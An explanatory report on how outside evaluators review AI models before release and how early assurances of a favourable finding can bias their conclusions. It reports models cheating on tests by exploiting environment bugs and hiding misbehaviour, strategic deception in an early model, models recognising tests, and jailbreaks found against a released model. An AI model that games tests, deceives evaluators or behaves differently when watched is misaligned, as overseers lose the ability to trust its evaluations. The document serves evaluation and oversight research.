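# Early assurances by external evaluators before an AI model is released

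## How outside reviews of AI models run and what counts as an early assurance

Companies that build large AI models (*developers*) test them before release, and many also let outside organisations test them. An outside organisation that tests a model or examines the developer's claims about the model's safety is an *external evaluator*, or an *auditor* if it checks claims or practices against a stated standard. The *review* is the whole engagement, from the signing of terms to the final report, and the *final finding* is the evaluator's conclusion at the end of the review.

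The developer often has reason to ask how a review is going long before it ends. One possible answer is an *early assurance*, in which the evaluator tells the developer before the review ends that the final finding will, or probably will, be favourable.

The argument for outside review is that without it, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop in October 2024 (quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). However, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires developers to submit to outside review, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it for large developers.

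The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes outside evaluators who check or repeat the developer's own tests, evaluators who use their own methods, and specialists who help the developer's staff design tests for internal use. These specialists may never issue a finding on the model, so the question of an early assurance arises mainly for the other two groups.

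### The evaluators

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, by the estimate that Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR. These names recur:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions.
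- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour such as deception and builds tools for that work.
- Goodfire analyses what goes on inside a model, a field known as interpretability. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the "primary audience" for its work is the company's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads Accenture's evaluation work inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.
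- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, is its American counterpart.

Britain and the United States also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of governments that drew up shared guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). SecureBio, a smaller, nonprofit organisation that tests what models know about biology and how they might help someone misuse it, publishes unusually specific accounts of which model version it had access to and when.

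Most of these groups have worked from outside, through a temporary connection to the model. In autumn 2026 some of them agreed to become *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on narrower terms. Transluce expressly denies that its access is "employee-like".

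### The stages of a review

GPT-5.6 Sol is a convenient example because METR and SecureBio both reviewed it and published accounts. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026.

A review starts with terms that set what the evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may later publish. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and accessed the model remotely. It also received the model's raw chain of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) and OpenAI's replies to a questionnaire on risk. Time is usually short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside groups often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. For a later OpenAI model, Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such reviews, an independent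 evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Next the developer shares an early version of the model. Training and adjustment may still be going on, so the evaluator receives a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the model at one moment. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol during its review and reported mainly on one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio evidently relied on the developer for that description. It also tested a "railfree" variant, which lacks both the outer filters and the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. Testing this variant shows what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards, but little about how well the safeguards hold.

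The evaluator then tests the model. SecureBio had access to an earlier model, GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran question sets on virology and molecular biology and set the model multi-step design tasks. Three of its biologists also spent a combined total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two checkpoints. Raw results can need a lot of interpretation. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regarded neither figure as a robust measurement.

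Results begin to reach the developer while tests are still running or soon after. A *preliminary finding* is a result based on the evidence seen so far and reported before the review ends. Sharing such findings is a normal part of the work. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the decision to release. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers reviews of a developer's whole safety argument most effective when reviewers and developer exchange comments repeatedly. OpenAI also asks its assessors to allow time to fix findings before publication, as one of its seven principles for them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

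The evaluator then sends the developer a draft, and the developer corrects facts and asks for redactions. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them remove results because they are unfavourable. In the GPT-5.6 Sol review, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff were checking only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that were based on non-public information.

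The developer decides whether to release a model and may release it in stages. OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request. It planned a wider release within weeks and said that testing would continue in between. The developer usually publishes its own safety report, the *system card*, with the release, and this often mentions outside results. The evaluator's report may appear at the same time, as METR's did, but outside testing can also come later. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards only after the limited release, and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%.

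Embedded reviews take longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, across training, evaluation and internal use, so there may be no single launch that the final report would come before.

### When the developer wants to know

A developer can ask about the likely result at almost any stage, but the question is most pressing when the developer signs the terms, when the first test results come in, when it reads the draft, and just before it decides whether to release the model.

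Some of the reasons for seeking an evaluator's view early are good. Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds of dangerous capability, and a model that crosses one needs additional safeguards, which take time to build, before the developer proceeds. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol's protections and strengthening them, whereas SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about one week in total. If the evaluator reports a serious fault on its last day, the developer must either delay the launch or release the model with the fault.

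Other reasons have to do with planning. A launch date involves customers, computing capacity and publicity, and the developer needs to know what an outside report published on the same day will contain when it writes its system card. These reasons are not improper, but they call for different information than repairing a safeguard does. An engineer making repairs needs to know which prompts got through the safeguard, and a preliminary finding provides that. "You will probably be fine" doesn't help the engineer and is useful chiefly to the person deciding whether to keep the launch date.

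### Five kinds of early statement

An evaluator testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests might tell the developer any of the following before the tests are finished. These statements are invented examples.

| Subject of the statement | Example | Early assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | "You will get our draft on the 14th and have five days to mark confidential passages." | No |
| Pass criteria | "We will call the safeguards adequate if the model refuses at least 90% of the high-risk prompts." | No |
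| Preliminary finding | "The model has refused 184 of the 200 prompts we have run so far." | No |
| Forecast of the final finding | "We expect to conclude that the safeguards are adequate." | Yes |
| Promise of the final finding | "Our report will say the safeguards are adequate, so go ahead with the launch." | Yes |

The preliminary finding differs from the forecast in what the evaluator has to do if the remaining prompts go badly. Any developer can work out that 184 refusals in 200 is 92%, which is above the 90% bar, but an evaluator that reported only the count has nothing to take back, because the count was true when it gave it. One that offered a forecast has to tell the developer that its judgement was wrong, and one that made a promise has to break it. An evaluator's *reversal cost* is what it loses by contradicting its own early assurance, and only the forecast and the promise create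 one.

Whether a statement counts as an early assurance should depend on what the developer could reasonably think the evaluator has committed itself to, which the wording alone doesn't always settle. "Nothing worrying so far" is phrased as a preliminary finding, but a developer days away from a launch will hear it as a forecast. A forecast with a probability attached, such as "about 80% likely to pass", is still an early assurance, though a milder one. An early warning that the model will probably fail is not an early assurance, although an evaluator might also find it awkward to withdraw.

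Some favourable-sounding sentences are harmless. OpenAI's plan for Apollo Research, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims to assess, including that training "did not incentivize subversion". This is a hypothesis for Apollo to test, so it belongs with statements about what the review will examine, even though it looks like a verdict out of context. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers only procedure, including access, redactions and the handling of disputes, and Transluce adds that it cannot predict exactly what its final report will include.

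A forecast also needs a definite outcome to be judged against, and reviews do not always produce one. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own framework, which is a yes-or-no finding. SecureBio did not give GPT-5.5 a pass or fail. It ended its review by calling the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "a critical biosecurity consideration", and it was uncertain whether the safeguards would withstand a determined user. *Favourable* is therefore defined fairly broadly, as a finding that supports the developer's safety claim or places the model below a threshold that would delay or restrict its release.

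"Assurance" has an older technical sense that can be confused with the one in "early assurance". In auditing, it is the confidence that a finished report gives its readers, and proposals to grade AI audits by "assurance level" use it that way. It can also mean the work that produces that confidence. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take their usage from business accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements against the facts and assurance also examines the processes behind them. They see audits as more retrospective and punitive, and want AI assurance to be constructive and to run throughout a system's development. Assurance in this technical sense comes from evidence, whereas an early assurance is a remark made before all the evidence is in. A developer may therefore receive a very confident early assurance in a review whose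 final report justifies little confidence. The continuous, cooperative process that Kim and colleagues recommend would also give evaluator and developer many more occasions to talk before the review ends.

### Prior commitments and conflicts of interest

A *conflict of interest* is an interest of the evaluator that could reasonably be expected to influence its finding, whether or not it does. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed other ties to them, NPR reported. It said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", and that some staff on the project in question have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other firms. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this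 small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

More than 100 AI researchers proposed a minimum standard for embedded evaluators in an open letter of 18 September 2026. Under this standard, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant business with them and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

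The letter's three conditions all concern ownership and money. A *prior commitment* is broader, covering anything an evaluator has said, signed or accepted that gives it something to lose if it later reaches an unfavourable finding. A fee that depends on the result and an early assurance are both prior commitments, but the letter would forbid only the fee. Agreeing in advance on a test method or a publication date is not a prior commitment, since an evaluator can keep such an agreement whatever it finds.

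The two notions therefore overlap but are not the same. Personal friendships or a valuable consulting contract can give an evaluator a conflict of interest before it says anything about the model. A nonprofit with its own funding and no ties to the developer could meet every condition in the letter, tell the developer on the third day that the model will pass, and by the tenth day have its own interest in the model passing.

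## What an evaluator can know before the review ends

An evaluator who has seen part of the evidence can honestly say what will follow if the rest is similar. When METR reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5, it made such a forecast, judging that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. When OpenAI later built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the new model was an incremental step. It found no changes relevant to these risks in the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools and resources. It also estimated that the model could complete software tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes with a 50% success rate, which was on trend. The forecast held, and METR could check it because it covered only incremental changes.

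Evaluators usually don't state the conditions on an early assurance. "We expect to conclude that the safeguards are adequate" assumes that the developer won't change the model, that the remaining tests will resemble the ones so far, that the tests draw out what the model can do, that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, and that customers will get the same safeguards that were tested. Even when all of these conditions hold, clean early results predict the final finding less reliably than most people would guess.

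### A review of 300 trials

Suppose an evaluator plans 300 trials of a safeguard and will report favourably only if none of them fails. Each trial is a dangerous request, and it fails if the model complies. None of the first 100 trials fails.

Let *p* be the chance that any one trial fails. The chance of 100 clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)^100. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.03, so the evaluator cannot yet rule out that the safeguard fails on about 3% of requests. Getting the bound down to about 1% takes 300 clean trials. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean trials.)

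The bound limits how bad the safeguard could be, but the developer wants to know how likely the review is to end well. To answer that, the evaluator needs a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what it believed about *p* before the first trial. Under a uniform prior, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. After 100 clean trials, the updated distribution has density 101(1 − *p*)^100. The chance that the other 200 trials are also clean is the average of (1 − *p*)^200 over that distribution:

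∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^200 · 101(1 − *p*)^100 d*p* = 101/301 ≈ 34%

A uniform prior is pessimistic for a safeguard that the developer has already tested and repaired. A Beta(1,99) prior is more optimistic, with an average failure rate of only 1%. After 100 perfect trials, it gives a 199/399, or about 50%, chance of passing. So even with this prior, an evaluator who says "you will probably pass" at that point has no better than even odds of being right.

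| Clean trials so far | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance that the rest are clean, uniform prior | Chance that the rest are clean, Beta(1,99) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.3% | 25% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34% | 50% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 67% | 75% |
| 270 | 1.1% | 90% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | finished | finished |

With a uniform prior, the evaluator has to run 270 of the 300 trials before it can be 90% sure of the result. To be that sure after 100 trials, it would have needed to believe before testing that the safeguard fails about once in 1,700 requests. The forecast would then depend almost entirely on that belief, which probably came from the developer's test results.

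The odds are so poor partly because the pass mark is strict. If the evaluator allowed up to three failures in 300 trials, the same 100 clean trials would give an 81% chance of a pass under the uniform prior. But a pass could then be a weaker finding, because after three failures the evaluator could only conclude that the failure rate was below about 2.6%.

All these figures hold only if the trials are independent, the chance of failure is the same in each, and the model does not change. Real reviews often break these conditions. A hundred prompts that reword the same ten requests may provide little more information than ten prompts. If the evaluator runs standard question sets first and leaves its most skilled attackers for the last week, the remaining 200 trials are harder than the first 100, and the true odds are worse than 34% or 50%. If the developer supplies a new checkpoint after trial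 100, then strictly speaking the count restarts at zero, although the evaluator may have good reason to think the two versions behave alike.

### Changing models and models that recognise tests

Apollo Research reviewed an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the system card that Anthropic published with the model that May, Apollo found so much strategic deception that it advised against releasing that version internally or publicly. Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, said it had dealt with the problem, and released a later version. By the launch, Apollo's unfavourable finding described a version that Anthropic no longer proposed to release, and a favourable finding can go out of date in the same way, with worse consequences.

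Developers and evaluators often have to assume that an earlier version of a model is close enough to the final one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two forms of one model, covers experiments on how much the model could help people make biological and chemical weapons. Most of the work with human experts used an earlier version that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. Anthropic reasonably expected the dangerous capabilities of this version and the final one to be "broadly similar", but did not directly compare them.

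A model's behaviour can also change when the model itself does not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this *configuration drift* in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal whose many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If the developer relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or sends some users' requests to a different model, an earlier result no longer describes what people are using. Two days after releasing Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic changed how one of its safeguards behaved and revised the system card to match.

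Even if the model doesn't change, a test measures only the abilities the evaluator managed to draw out. Britain's AISI ran early checkpoints of Mythos 5 through simulated attacks on computer networks. In one simulation, which no model had completed, Mythos 5 repeatedly reached step 21 of 23. AISI said that letting the model work through more text would probably improve its performance. The model's failure to complete the attack in this test is therefore weak evidence that it would still fail if someone let it work through more text.

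More trials don't help much if the model can tell that it is in a test. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, recognised tests so often that Apollo could draw no meaningful conclusion about its alignment and gave no formal assessment. Such a model can have one failure rate in tests and another in ordinary use, so even if all 300 trials in the example were clean, the 1% bound would apply only to behaviour in tests. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does not always put this awareness into words.

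In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI shared incidents from internal use. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An early report that nothing worrying has been found could therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, and METR thinks an evaluator cannot tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

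The same review also shows how much a result can depend on how cheating is counted. From the same runs, METR calculated task-length estimates of about 11 hours, more than 270 hours and, when it excluded the cheating attempts, 71 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the third estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because the exclusion left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but that rule can only be applied to cheating that somebody has found. An evaluator who passed on raw scores before checking them would have pointed the developer towards the highest estimate.

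METR could still place the model below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities together suggested that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art. So an evaluator may be able to tell fairly early which side of a distant threshold a model is on, even when it can't measure the model well. In this case, METR had to rely partly on OpenAI, which had supplied the benchmark scores.

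### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few vetted organisations. The difference was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect requests on dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks and usually pass them to a weaker model. The case for releasing Fable 5 publicly therefore depended heavily on how hard it was to *jailbreak*, or get round its safeguards. A universal jailbreak opens up most or all dangerous cyber tasks, while a narrow one works only for a particular task.

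Most of the results before launch were favourable. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outside testers competing for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. According to the system card, the public part of this competition drew about 100,000 attempts, two of which led to jailbreaks for single tasks. These attempts were on Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and participants attacked Fable 5 itself only in a private competition. An unnamed partner also tested Fable 5 and found that the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 published jailbreak techniques.

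Within a few hours, AISI's testers had developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days they extended it to some tasks in which the model carries out several steps by itself, though they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. AISI described these as interim results from a short testing period, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. AISI and the unnamed partner had tried much the same kind of request, but the partner used published techniques and AISI developed its own method. The model got a perfect score on the partner's test, so a forecast based on that partner's results alone would have missed the jailbreak AISI found.

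On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline, Stan wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

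Anthropic complied with the directive but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said that if the whole industry had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, essentially all new releases would halt. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

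Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, confirmed the change and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks and to collaborate with the government on future releases.

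None of these accounts mentions an early assurance, and AISI labelled its findings as interim. The Amazon report also did not prove the earlier testers wrong. They had found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic said the Amazon technique was narrow and of a kind it had expected people to find. Anthropic also said there was still no known universal jailbreak as of 30 June.

The episode is better evidence that a developer may learn little about how its launch will go from a correct finding about safeguards. A tester who told Anthropic in early June "we have found no universal jailbreak so far" would have been right, but one who said "the safeguards are fine, go ahead" would also have been predicting what other researchers would find and how the government would react. The tester would have had no good basis for that prediction because, as Anthropic pointed out afterwards, the industry has no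 agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak and governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

It is harder to say whether the order was justified, and so whether the favourable results before launch had missed something serious. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, and that US government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But both claims come from Anthropic, which also says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is also unclear whether AISI would have found a universal jailbreak with more time before the launch. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release.

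### What a finished audit can claim

Evaluators shouldn't promise more in an early statement than the finished review could support, and what the review can support depends on how deep it goes. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show that depth. The table's third column paraphrases their sample conclusions for each level.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
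|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of the model, some internal information | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | We reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
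| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | We can see all major training runs, and there was no undisclosed run above the agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties working together |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

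AAL-1 was the highest level in existing practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Higher levels also require the auditor to be more independent.

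In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditor gives the length of the test and reports only that it found no evidence of a particular ability. An auditor at this level that tells the developer on day five that "the safeguards are adequate" has probably claimed more than it could defend on the last day, however well the remaining tests go.

An early forecast depends on fewer assumptions when the audit is deeper. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the developer says on trust. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the model under review is the one in use, and looks inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. At AAL-3, automatic monitoring is meant to catch changes in behaviour and undisclosed training. But a longer audit also gives the developer more time to change things, so an auditor in the second month of an AAL-2 audit isn't necessarily better able to predict how it will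 end than an AAL-1 auditor in the second week.

Brundage and colleagues warn that even a final, correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

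An evaluator can sometimes have good reason to expect a favourable conclusion even when early results are poor, because the developer can repair faults before the report comes out. Brundage and colleagues mostly use favourable conclusions as their examples for this reason. But this forecast depends largely on whether the repairs will work, which the evaluator has not yet tested. It would be more accurate to say "we expect to report favourably if the two faults we found are gone when we retest".

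## How an early assurance can bias the final finding

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example, which requires a 90% refusal rate and has seen 184 refusals in 200 prompts, has told the developer that it expects to find the safeguards adequate. On the remaining 100 prompts, the model clearly refuses 82, clearly complies with 10, and gives 8 answers that are hard to classify, such as a refusal followed by a few general hints. The model now has 266 clear refusals and needs 270 out of 300 to pass, so it passes if at least four of the eight unclear answers count as refusals.

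The early statement can affect the finding even if nobody lies. Any evaluator would have to classify these eight answers, but this one also has a reason not to count too many as failures, because it would then have to reverse its early statement.

The forecast may also have affected which evidence the evaluator collected. With two days left, the evaluator could run more standard prompts or let its most skilled attackers try whatever they like. If it expects the model to pass, the second option looks like a lot of work that is unlikely to find much. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2018) describe a similar problem in financial auditing, where following up a red flag takes extra effort from both auditor and client and may only turn up an acceptable explanation.

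People also judge evidence by whether it fits what they already think. Edwards (1996) calls this the *prior belief effect*. It leads two people with opposing beliefs to disagree about how strong the same evidence is, and they may end up further apart after seeing it. Koehler (1993) hypothesised that scientists judge the quality of studies this way too, and that the effect grows with the strength of the belief.

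Some of this is reasonable. A surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a bug in the test, so it deserves a more careful check. The first 184 refusals also remain good evidence after a bad final week. But checking only the unwelcome results can bias the finding. If the evaluator rereads the ten clear failures to see whether any were really refusals, it should also reread some of the refusals for the opposite mistake.

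### A rule for when to reverse

Finally, the evaluator has to decide what to report. The rule below illustrates how the downside of reversing an early assurance could affect that decision. Nobody has measured the quantities in this rule for a real evaluator.

Let *p* now be the probability, in the evaluator's own view, that the model fails the standard. Let *L* be the cost to the evaluator of a wrong pass, *F* the cost of a wrong fail, and *r* the reversal cost. Reporting a pass has an expected cost of *pL*. Reporting a fail costs *F* if the model actually meets the standard, which has probability 1 − *p*, and it costs *r* either way because the evaluator has contradicted itself. The evaluator therefore reports a fail only if

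*pL* > (1 − *p*)*F* + *r*, which is the same as *p* > (*F* + *r*)/(*F* + *L*).

The table shows this threshold for *F* = 1 and two values of *L*.

| Reversal cost *r* | Threshold for a fail, *L* = 4 | Threshold for a fail, *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 (never reports a fail) | 0.5 |

With *L* = 4, an evaluator who has given no assurance fails the model if it sees more than a 20% chance that the model falls short. An evaluator who has given an assurance and faces a reversal cost of 3 must be more than 80% sure. With a reversal cost of 4, it never reverses, even when certain that the model falls short, because contradicting itself is as bad for it as passing a model that falls short.

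*L* includes only the harm a wrong pass does to the evaluator, although most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The less of that harm the evaluator bears, the smaller the reversal cost that can keep it from reversing its assurance. If *L* and *F* are both 1, a reversal cost of 1 is enough.

The last column accounts for the evaluator's fear of a public error. A wrong pass may embarrass an evaluator more if it promised the pass in advance. If an early assurance creates a reversal cost of 1 but raises *L* from 4 to 9, the two effects cancel out and the threshold stays at 0.2. Whether early assurances make evaluators more lenient overall therefore can't be determined from the rule alone. It depends on which of the two increases more, and on whether the evaluator thinks anyone would discover a wrong pass.

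Biased weighing of evidence and a reversal cost can also together change a finding that neither would change alone. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that the model fails the standard, then gets results that are nine times as likely if the model fails as if it passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to 50%. A biased evaluator that treats the results as only three times as likely arrives at 25%. With *L* = 4 and *F* = 1, the unbiased evaluator reports a fail even with a reversal cost of 1, since 50% is above the 40% threshold. The biased evaluator reports a fail if it has no reversal cost, since 25% is above the 20% threshold, but passes the model if its reversal cost is 1, since 25% is below 40%.

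Besides passing or failing a model, real evaluators can call the result inconclusive, narrow the claim or ask for more time. An evaluator with something to lose by reversing an early assurance may therefore write a vaguer report rather than falsely pass the model, and the vagueness would be harder for an outsider to notice than a false pass.

An evaluator may be reluctant to reverse an early assurance for several reasons. Admitting a mistake is embarrassing, and the developer may have set a launch date based on the forecast. An evaluator that needs the developer's money or access may worry about losing them. Reversing its view may also reduce its influence. *Source credibility theory* concerns what makes people trust a speaker, and *Audit Committee Member Support for Proposed Audit Adjustments* (2003) applies it to audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit. The paper predicts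 that committee members will give less support to a correction to the accounts if the auditor first agreed with management that none was needed. Similarly, a developer's safety staff might discount a late warning from an evaluator that told them two weeks earlier that everything looked fine.

### Experiments with auditors

The experiment closest to this situation is in *An Investigation of Auditors’ Judgments when Companies Release Earnings before Audit Completion* (Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder, 2018). About 70% of US public companies announce their annual earnings before the auditor has finished, on average 16 days earlier. The auditors in the study reported that about 18% of the audit hours typically remained at that point. If the auditor then insists on a correction, the company has to revise figures that investors have already seen.

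The study used 114 auditors from seven accounting firms, most of them partners or directors, with a median of 17 years' experience. Each read about an invented company whose tax accounts relied on optimistic profit forecasts, and a memo in which the audit team's tax specialists questioned those forecasts. Half of the auditors learned that the company had published its earnings 16 days earlier, and the other half learned that it was still drafting the announcement. The audit committee also varied. The ordinary one met the legal minimum, while the strong one asked probing questions and took an active part in resolving accounting problems. The auditors then rated how likely they were to require a correction, on an 11-point scale.

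With an ordinary committee, the average rating was 7.69 when the earnings were in draft and 6.46 when the company had published them. With a strong committee, the ratings were 8.12 and 7.79, too close to count as a real difference. The gap of about 1.2 points under the ordinary committee is significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that publication can only make auditors more lenient. The study's main planned comparison, which compared auditors who had both published earnings and an ordinary committee with all the other auditors, gave a clearer result (*p* = 0.012).

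In this experiment, the company made the public commitment and the auditor had promised nothing. The findings are therefore better evidence about the pressure not to overturn an announced result than about people's wish to stay consistent with what they have said. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if a developer announced a launch date before the review ended.

Bhaskar and colleagues also asked the auditors how far they had aimed to build "a justifiable case" that the company's tax figure was reasonable. On average, this aim was strongest among auditors with published earnings and an ordinary committee, although the planned comparison was not significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.094). Auditors who reported the aim more strongly were less likely to require a correction and opened fewer of six optional documents. Three of the documents supported the company's forecasts and three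 undermined them. These auditors opened fewer of both kinds, so they seem to have searched less overall rather than looked only for supporting evidence.

Most of the auditors probably didn't know that publication had influenced them. Among those whose client had published its earnings and had an ordinary committee, about 70% thought that colleagues at their level would have reached the same assessment if the announcement had still been a draft. This evidence is indirect because it depends on what the auditors believed about their colleagues, but it fits an unintended bias better than a deliberate favour to the client.

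The reversal rule assumes that the evaluator's private view stays accurate and only its report changes. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that private views can change too. In their second experiment, 112 paid volunteers were put in groups of four to play a buyer, a seller and an agent for each in the sale of an invented company. The agents first gave a report that both sides could see. They then gave the experimenter a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. On average, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

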